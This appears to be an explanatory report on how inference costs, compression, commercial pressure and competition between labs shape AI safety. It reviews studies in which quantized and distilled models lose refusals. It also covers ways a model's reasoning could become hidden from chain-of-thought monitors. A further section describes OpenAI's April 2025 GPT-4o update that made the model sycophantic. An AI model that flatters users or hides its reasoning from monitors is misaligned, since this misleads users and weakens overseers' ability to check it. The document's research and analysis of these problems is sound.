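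Higher inference requirements would also slow some risks. Amodei has estimated that a lab could use its training chips to run millions of copies of a new model. If each copy needs 100 times more inference, the lab can run only 1% as many, and the model's immediate effect on the world is smaller. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. Stolen or openly released models would be less dangerous because their users would still have to pay for the inference.

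Regulation based on training computation would work less well, however. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for its stricter rules. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform almost as well as one trained with 10^27 if it had 10,000 times more inference. Counting inference in the threshold wouldn't easily solve this, because regulators would then have to assess how people use a model as well as the model itself.

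Compressing inference weakens the limits that Ord describes. If prices keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a system that costs 100 times too much to replace a worker will become competitive in two to three years. Stolen models will become cheaper to run at the same rate. Cheaper inference doesn't make thresholds based on training more effective, because it also makes it easier to raise a small model's performance.

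Ord's Forethought essay also considers labs that use the extra inference during training. A lab lets a model reason at length, distils the results into a new model that reaches similar answers quickly, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its network's quick estimates guided a search through many possible moves, the search found better moves than the network alone, and DeepMind trained the network to predict those moves. Ord sees this process as a possible form of recursive self-improvement. But the rules of Go settle who won, and labs have no test that clear outside fields such as mathematics and programming.

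### Do quantized models still refuse?

To test whether compression makes a model less safe, researchers usually give the original model and its compressed copy the same harmful requests. For *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated the answers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to 1,067 questions. They judged 90.59% of the answers safe at 16 bits and 90.75% safe at 4 bits with a method called QUIK, so QUIK did no detectable harm. With a different method at 2 bits, they judged only 78.81% safe, although nearly half of the drop came from garbled answers rather than harmful ones.

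The best compression method depended on the model. On another model, Mistral 7B, QUIK lowered the share of answers that an automated judge rated safe from 84.8% to 76.4%. AWQ, also at 4 bits, lowered that share by less than two percentage points but did worse than QUIK on Llama.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found larger losses in two older models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. All four quantization methods tested made both models comply with more harmful requests. Under one setting for word selection, Llama complied with 25.1% of harmful requests before compression and 42.4% after AWQ reduced its weights to 4 bits.

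The other methods also retrain the model, and the retraining may do more harm than the rounding. QLoRA, for example, raised Llama's compliance on a standard test from 0.3% to 42.3% at 4 bits and to 41.7% at 8 bits, where rounding errors are far smaller. When the retraining data consisted of ten harmful examples, compliance at 4 bits reached 85.3%. Retraining doesn't explain the results for AWQ, which involves none and still did badly at 8 bits in these tests. Later studies of 8-bit copies found little or no effect.

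Quality checks can miss safety damage from compression. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six small models in various number formats, for 51 combinations in all. In ten of them, the quality of ordinary answers held up while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose answers moved closer to the reference answers as its refusals collapsed. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies failed in this way. In GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, refusals changed by less than 3 percentage points at 5 to 8 bits.

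Kadadekar also examined calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Changes in calibration barely correlated with lost refusals, so a calibration test would not have identified the dangerous copies. This result does not show how much compression harms calibration itself.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested an explanation for why these audits disagree, using three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and a plan written in advance. On 400 prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. At 4 bits it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

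The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, became more harmful in a different test. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, it continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Based on human labels, the increase was larger, at about 19 percentage points, but with a wide margin of error. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test, and neither did the 8-bit copies. Individual answers changed at 8 bits, but about as many became safer as more harmful.

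Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had a similar effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among nearby parameters, or replacing them with random noise, raised refusals in some copies and lowered them in others, but had almost no effect on average. Reversing the real errors pushed the estimated effect the other way, and enlarging them made it stronger. The change in refusals therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs between compression tools, as well as on the number of bits.

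When only half of the real error was added to Llama, the model predicted text almost as well as before but complied 5.8 points less often. A developer who checked only perplexity would probably have missed the change in compliance. These were small models, and Kaya was the only human labeller, but the result helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 points less often after GPTQ compression, while Kaya found that a GPTQ copy of the same model complied 5 points less often. They tested different copies with different prompts.

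*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a model's ability to refuse is concentrated in particular layers, mostly near the middle of the network, which may make refusal especially vulnerable to compression. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites more reassuring earlier work, in which moderate 4-bit compression preserved or even improved some measures of trustworthiness.

Developers can repair much of the damage once they notice it. Chen and colleagues gave the original and compressed models the same prompts and trained the compressed model to prefer the original's answers, changing only the parameters most important for safety. After 1.2 hours of GPU time, a QLoRA copy of Llama complied with just 2.4% of harmful requests. For AWQ, they skipped the training and kept the most safety-critical parameters at 16 bits. This gave up some of the memory saving but reduced compliance from 42.4% to 25.0%,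 matching the original model.

### Do distilled models still refuse?

Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. Budathoki and colleagues distilled larger models into three small models that already had safety training, using about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They did this with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model fulfilled on two tests.

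| Student model | Test | Before distillation | After, with chat template | After, without chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

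Removing the chat template protected refusals but made the students less useful. Llama scored 24.8 for the quality of its ordinary answers without the template, against 29.0 with it. Training Llama on the same data with the template but without a teacher also raised its HarmBench rate, to 22.5%, so some of the loss of refusals comes from further training of any kind.

Larger comparisons also found weaker safety in some distilled models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) tested 32 open models and found that those distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were consistently less safe than the models they started from. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that, in Chinese-language tests, six distilled models refused slightly less often than their base models but also gave fewer harmful answers. Extra safety training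 then cut the share of harmful answers from 3.13% to 1.55%.

Distillation can make a model less safe even when its teacher gives safe answers. The students in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) became less safe, even though attacks on their teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, succeeded only 3.1% of the time. The suggested explanation is that distillation magnified the teacher's small flaws. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that even R1's safe answers often came with risky patterns in the written reasoning, such as no awareness of the danger. Removing every affected example would have left only 6.6% of the data.

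These experiments are better evidence about careless compression than about the models frontier labs sell. Most of them used small open models and ended soon after distillation, whereas a lab can give a distilled model its own safety training and test it before release. But labs rarely publish how they compress the models they serve, so outsiders can't easily check whether they do it well. The strongest practical lesson is that safety testing the original model can't replace testing the compressed one.

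### Shorter and hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and safety staff can monitor this text, called the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several labs and safety organisations, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity". According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), monitoring works only if, whenever a model needs to reason to do something harmful, the incriminating reasoning appears in the text in a form that a monitor can read. Monitoring fails if the text is illegible or in code, or if the model doesn't write the reasoning down.

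A penalty on length could cause any of these failures. It rewards a model for dropping words that don't improve its score, including words that only help a human reader. The model might drift into a private shorthand or do more of its reasoning internally. Latent reasoning would go further by having the model pass its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. This could save many tokens, but it would leave a monitor with little or nothing to read.

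However, shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse. The danger depends on which words the model drops. A mild length penalty might remove only repetition, and a monitor can read 500 clear words more carefully than 50,000.

Researchers have measured losses of monitorability from causes other than compression. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) traced one loss to rewards that failed to capture what the developer wanted, and listed latent reasoning among the wider concerns. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrated failures in some cases where the model had to write out its reasoning to solve the problem. Earlier experiments had found failures only where the model could have answered without the text, which was consistent with the reassuring idea that a model can't hide reasoning it has to write down. OpenAI reported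 in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, but this doesn't establish that compression was responsible.

Labs could help settle the question by publishing measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, using the best test available at the time. If a lab published these indicators before and after training a model to reason more briefly, outsiders could see whether the training had made the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

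## How does the drive for more output shape what is built and released?

The drive for more output pulls frontier labs towards products that people will use heavily and pay for soon. It also affects how models behave, because labs train and test them partly on signs of users' approval. "Output" can mean several things, though, and a lab can get more of one kind by giving up another.

### Four kinds of output

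Tokens are the easiest output to count, because labs bill by them. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, an arrangement the company calls "pay-for-intelligence", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Heavy use benefits the lab, its shareholders and the cloud companies that resell its models for a cut. But a token count doesn't separate useful work from waste, so a customer pays the same for 10,000 tokens of code whether or not the code runs.

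Outsiders can see product releases, so journalists and benchmarking companies count them. A release brings a lab attention and perhaps a higher ranking. Amar Ujala counted 44 models from four companies by mid-November. That count treats a cheaper version of an old model the same as a large gain in capability, and it doesn't show whether anyone uses either. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says that most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with".

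Labs measure user engagement through weekly users, ratings of answers and patterns of use. High figures help consumer product teams and make it easier for the company to raise money, but they don't measure whether the product benefited its users. Work to increase engagement can also take staff away from other releases. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 proved popular, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* reported from internal memos that the company paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT.

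Code and research produced inside a lab are the hardest for outsiders to check, because the lab holds the records and its executives have a reason to present the work favourably. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Labs often report the share of their code that AI writes, but that share is a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' online code contributions by only 3.6%.

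### Revenue and the stock market

Revenue gives investors a single number for judging a lab. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on 26 October, and from an amendment of 2 November.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | $41 million | Company filing |
| Anthropic | 2024 | $386 million | Company filing |
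| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Amended company filing |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.07 billion | Press reports of a leaked audited statement |

According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the writer Ed Zitron made the OpenAI statement public and the Financial Times verified it. The statement also showed an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Altman had said that OpenAI would finish 2025 with $20 billion in annualized revenue, which doesn't contradict the lower revenue figure. Annualized revenue projects revenue from a recent period, often a month, over a whole year, so at a fast-growing company it is well above what customers have paid.

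Investors who get used to rapid growth soon expect it. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then rose by 47% in the third. thezvi, working from a slightly lower early figure, called the third-quarter rise "not good growth".

Anthropic needs growth to pay for chips it has already ordered. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, it would bring in about $67.8 billion over a year. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments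 at the end of September, so it isn't about to run out of money. But if it delayed a model and lost customers, it would still owe for the chips.

A stock market listing also gives an AI developer a share price that changes daily. Anthropic sold shares at $83 on 18 November, and they opened the next morning at $111.50. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so the price affects their wealth. Public shareholders can't vote to make the company move faster, because the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Any pressure from shareholders must therefore come through staff pay and the cost of raising more money.

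Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that Amodei promised at the time of the listing, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." A quarter of falling revenue would be a better test of that promise than the record share sale was.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them even when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

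OpenAI adjusts such a model through reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Graders score each answer on whether it is correct, safe, helpful and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The weights on these signals determine which answers training favours. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

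An example with invented numbers shows how that can change behaviour. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.72. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.71. Training would then push the model towards flattery, although nobody had asked for it.

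Other changes probably contributed too. OpenAI had combined the new signal with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy and hadn't told its testers to look for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

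The testers had doubts about the new version, but it scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and succeeded in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it and OpenAI compared the results with the old version's. OpenAI launched it because those users liked it, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

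OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

OpenAI used users' immediate approval to help train the model and then to help decide whether it was ready, so the A/B test was badly suited to catching excessive approval-seeking. The testers who noticed something had only an impression to set against the numbers. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that it optimized for revenue or time spent in the app, but nearly all the evidence about its internal decisions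 comes from OpenAI itself.

### Does more output mean more value?

Software offers the best evidence on this question, because programmers' tools record each step between writing code and releasing a product. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

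Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Not all of the increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase from AI. Two alternative methods put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. However, these methods probably understate a benefit that grows with practice.

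The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Developers therefore apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to hit the target.

Review suffered instead, as the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% and the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Reassuringly, developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, but that measure misses security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. The company's target didn't track review, undone changes, or these problems.

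One company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of the extra spending may reflect a switch from Cursor, an earlier tool whose costs are missing from the data. And $856 is small compared with an engineer's salary, so the tool may still have been good value. But a lab that judged its usefulness by tokens sold would see a twentyfold gain, more than ten times the gain in the measure its customer chose.

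A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. Three generations of AI tools together raised commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 180%. They raised the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

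The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to do some of the later work, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not easily. A standard economic formula shows the effect on one stage of production:

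Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3

A is the code that comes from AI, H is the human effort available to check and finish it, and Y is the stage's output. All three start at 1, and the equal weights are only for illustration. If A rises to 2.8, matching the 180% increase in commits, and H stays the same, Y rises to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y only to 1.26. Labs can exceed this limit if AI also takes over the checking, as it was starting to do at the company with the mandate.

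Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on SourceForge, a download site. The number of new applications rose overall from mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after release, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share had almost no users. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies build for internal use, where much of the benefit could lie.

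More output has added some value in software, but much less than the largest counts would imply. A frontier lab that measures its progress by the amount of AI-written code could face a similar gap, although none of these studies examined one.

### Chips for customers or for research

A lab has to divide its chips between serving customers and developing new models. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes the choice as an equation:

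i + x + s = 1

In Gan's illustrative baseline, a lab uses 50% of its computing for research into greater capability, 5% for safety research, and 45% to serve customers. To double safety research without taking computing from customers, the lab has to cut capability research from 50% to 45%.

Anthropic's accounts give a rare view of how an AI company divides its compute. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the last two rows are the article's estimates.

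| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing for paying customers. It also told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply. Moving chips out of research would therefore have raised revenue at once, even if the additional customers had paid much less. Anthropic still put about two-thirds of its computing into training, research and internal use. It was evidently giving up current sales in the hope of a better model later, so it can't be trying to maximize current revenue alone. It doesn't disclose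 how it decides the split.

### Can deployment slow the frontier?

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that AI progress may regulate itself. Faster progress creates more demand for deployment, and serving more customers could then take resources away from developing the next model.

The most concrete part of Leicht's argument is about computing. The supply of chips for a given year depends largely on decisions made years earlier. If a new model proves very useful, customers will want many of those chips, which will leave fewer for research and raise the price of renting more. Cheaper inference helps only up to a point. In his example, an AI agent that can work for twice as long and is used twice as often needs four times the computing.

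Leicht also expects a popular product to change the company that makes it. The company hires more staff for marketing, legal work and reliability, its managers spend their time on customers, and it may lose the culture that produced its breakthroughs. He considers this the weakest of his three effects. The third effect is political, because people whose jobs or pastimes change very suddenly are more likely to demand a crackdown.

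A lab could try to avoid all this by keeping its best systems for internal research. Leicht replies that progress needs ever larger investments, and investors will want proof that AI works in the real world. He also doubts that AI systems could speed up AI research enough to overcome the limits on computing, but he concedes that anyone who expects them to will find his argument less persuasive.

Anthropic's accounts so far are evidence against the claim that serving customers takes computing away from research. Its revenue rose fourteenfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, yet the share of its computing that served paying customers fell from 44% to 27%. Spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Revenue and investors' expectations of more appear to have paid for research faster than customers' demand for chips displaced it. This is one company over one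 year, and the result could differ at a lab with less profitable customers or hundreds of millions of free users.

Even a large shift of chips towards customers might not slow research much. Gan models the time between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if a lab uses half of its computing for capability research, and 22.1 months if it uses a quarter. The delay is only about four months because Gan assumes that total computing doubles every six months and that extra research computing has diminishing returns. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, as Leicht fears, the delay would be longer.

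The pursuit of revenue could also slow the development of new models, even without a chip shortage. Training a new model costs billions of dollars, and Mikhailov argues that labs make more money by selling the models they already have. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, told PYMNTS that it makes economic sense to advance only as fast as the market can absorb. A lab with no close rival might do that. But because the lead changes every few weeks, a lab that paused development to sell its existing models would soon have a worse product than its competitors.

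## When does competition push labs to take more risk?

Competition pushes a lab to take more risk when rushing raises its expected gains from winning by more than it raises its own expected losses from a disaster. Other people would bear much of the harm, so rushing can be in each lab's interest even when every lab would be better off if they all took care.

In an example with invented numbers, two labs compete for a prize worth 100, which a disaster would destroy. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the probability of disaster is 5%. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time and the probability of disaster rises to 15%. If both rush, each again wins half the time, but the probability of disaster is 25%. A lab's expected payoff is the prize multiplied by its chance of winning and by the probability of avoiding disaster.

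| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A gets 47.5, B gets 47.5 | A gets 17, B gets 68 |
| Lab A rushes | A gets 68, B gets 17 | A gets 37.5, B gets 37.5 |

Lab A gains 20.5 by rushing, whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 68 instead of 47.5, and if B rushes, A gets 37.5 instead of 17. The same is true for B, so both rush and each gets 37.5, when each would have had 47.5 if both had been careful. Neither lab has misjudged the danger. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

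So far, each lab loses only the prize in a disaster. Suppose it also loses something worth L, such as the rest of its business or the lives of its staff. Rushing adds 10 percentage points to the probability of disaster, so it adds 0.10L to the lab's expected loss. Without that loss, the lab's expected gain from rushing is 20.5, so care becomes the better choice once L is more than 205, about twice the value of the prize.

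### More teams, more enmity and more information

The best-known formal model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each of n teams has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus safety is highest builds the first powerful AI. That team's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

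A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, and all n teams start at the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se. But the team loses d in value whenever it would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(ne), with s capped at 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety.

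If every team knows the others' skill, the leader has to worry about the runner-up, whose skill is lower by Δ. If the leader sets its safety at s, the runner-up can win by setting its own just below s − Δ. It will do this if winning that way is worth more to it than the s(1 − e) it gets by letting the leader win. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its safety at or below Δ/e, so a narrow lead forces it to take more risk.

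The table applies both formulas with μ = 1, averaging over the possible leads when skills are public.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any skills | Risk of disaster if everyone knows all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

*Racing to the Precipice* is best known for its surprising finding that a team cuts its precautions when it knows a rival is close. The leading frontier labs are very close to one another. The model's results also depend on skill. If μ were 2, making differences in skill larger relative to what a team could gain by taking risks, two teams with no information would take full precautions even at an enmity of 1.

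*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarises the main result, which is that each team can rationally cut safety even though this makes a calamity that nobody wins more likely. The result depends on the strong assumptions that the first powerful AI settles the contest for good and that each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't respond to its rivals.

### More labs and more resources

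*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows development.

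When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger part of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

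The same thing happens in the two-lab example if a disaster lowers each lab's payoff by an additional 200. When both rush, each has an expected payoff of −12.5. A lab that took care alone would do slightly worse, at −13, so both still rush. If both took care, each would have an expected payoff of 37.5.

Chief executives have a selfish reason to ask for regulation while they continue to race, because a rule that slows every lab could make each lab better off. Their public support for pacing therefore doesn't show that they have put safety ahead of profit, though it could be sincere even as they race.

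In this model, the effect of limiting firms' resources on safety depends on how many firms are competing. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each can put more into both speed and safety, but in a crowded market it increases the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore help when there are many labs and do harm when there are few. A publicly funded project that put safety first could also help, partly because private firms would respond by becoming more cautious.

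### When labs can respond to each other

Real labs choose between care and haste repeatedly. Suppose the two labs in the example compete for a new prize of 100 in every round until a disaster ends the game. Each promises to be careful until the other rushes, and to rush from then on. These promises keep both labs careful if each values next round's prize at more than about 53% of this round's. Rushing would gain a lab 20.5 now but lose it more than that later.

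*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) develops this idea in a model where two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research and institutions can handle AI up to some capability threshold, which rises at a fixed speed g, lower than the firms' maximum speed of 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability increases, with α larger than β.

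Firms that pace themselves stay exactly at the threshold and face no risk. Racing together raises their profit growth rate by (1 − g)(α − β) but exposes them to some risk of disaster. The effective hazard measures this risk as the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. If the effective hazard is smaller than the gain in growth, the firms race, and no threat from a rival can make lasting restraint worthwhile.

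A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it also loses its position. If the danger is greater than this loss, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival doesn't, so a permanent race is no longer stable. Between the two limits, both racing and pacing are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. If two firms are level at the threshold, each gets 0.40 per unit of its initial profits when both pace, and about 0.345 when both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down alone, against a rival that always races, gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, a tiny loss that is still enough to keep the race going.

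Firms are more likely to pace when safety progresses faster, when they are more patient, and when the technology is more dangerous, which gives them more to lose. But they may be unable to start pacing late. If safety has fallen too far behind, the leader would give up too much growth by waiting for it to catch up, so it keeps racing. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

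Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If a firm can develop a model in secret before releasing it, it can race during that time and gain a lead before its rival can react. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. In the middle range of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay between development and release is short enough.

How short the delay must be depends heavily on the danger. With the numbers above, the formula allows a delay of up to 0.61 units of time if the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold, but only 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6. The time unit is arbitrary, so these figures can't be converted into months, but they show how much difference early disclosure could make. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

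Fudenberg and Koh's finding that openness helps seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*. The findings differ mainly because *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that teams choose only once, so they can use the information to calculate how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms choose repeatedly, which also lets them use it to detect and respond to a rival that speeds up. Labs do choose repeatedly, so this assumption is closer to their situation, unless a lab believes it is about to win permanently.

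### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

Gan estimates how much competition speeds up development. In the baseline, three racing labs take 18 months to get from automated AI engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If all three followed a rule that maximized their joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%.

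Two forces explain the gap. The first is competition for commercial leadership, in which each month of lead improves a lab's odds of winning. Gan sets this effect so that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The second is the hazard externality, which means that a lab considers only its own potential losses from the danger its speed creates, even though the other labs have as much to lose.

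Gan expresses their combined effect as a hurdle, the reduction in danger that a lab requires before it will accept another month of delay:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a lab values a payoff that arrives a month later. κ measures how sensitive the contest is to arrival dates, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.0825. The contest contributes 0.075 of this, the hazard externality 0.005 and ordinary discounting 0.0025. Under a common rule, only discounting remains, so the hurdle falls to 0.0025, one thirty-third of its previous level.

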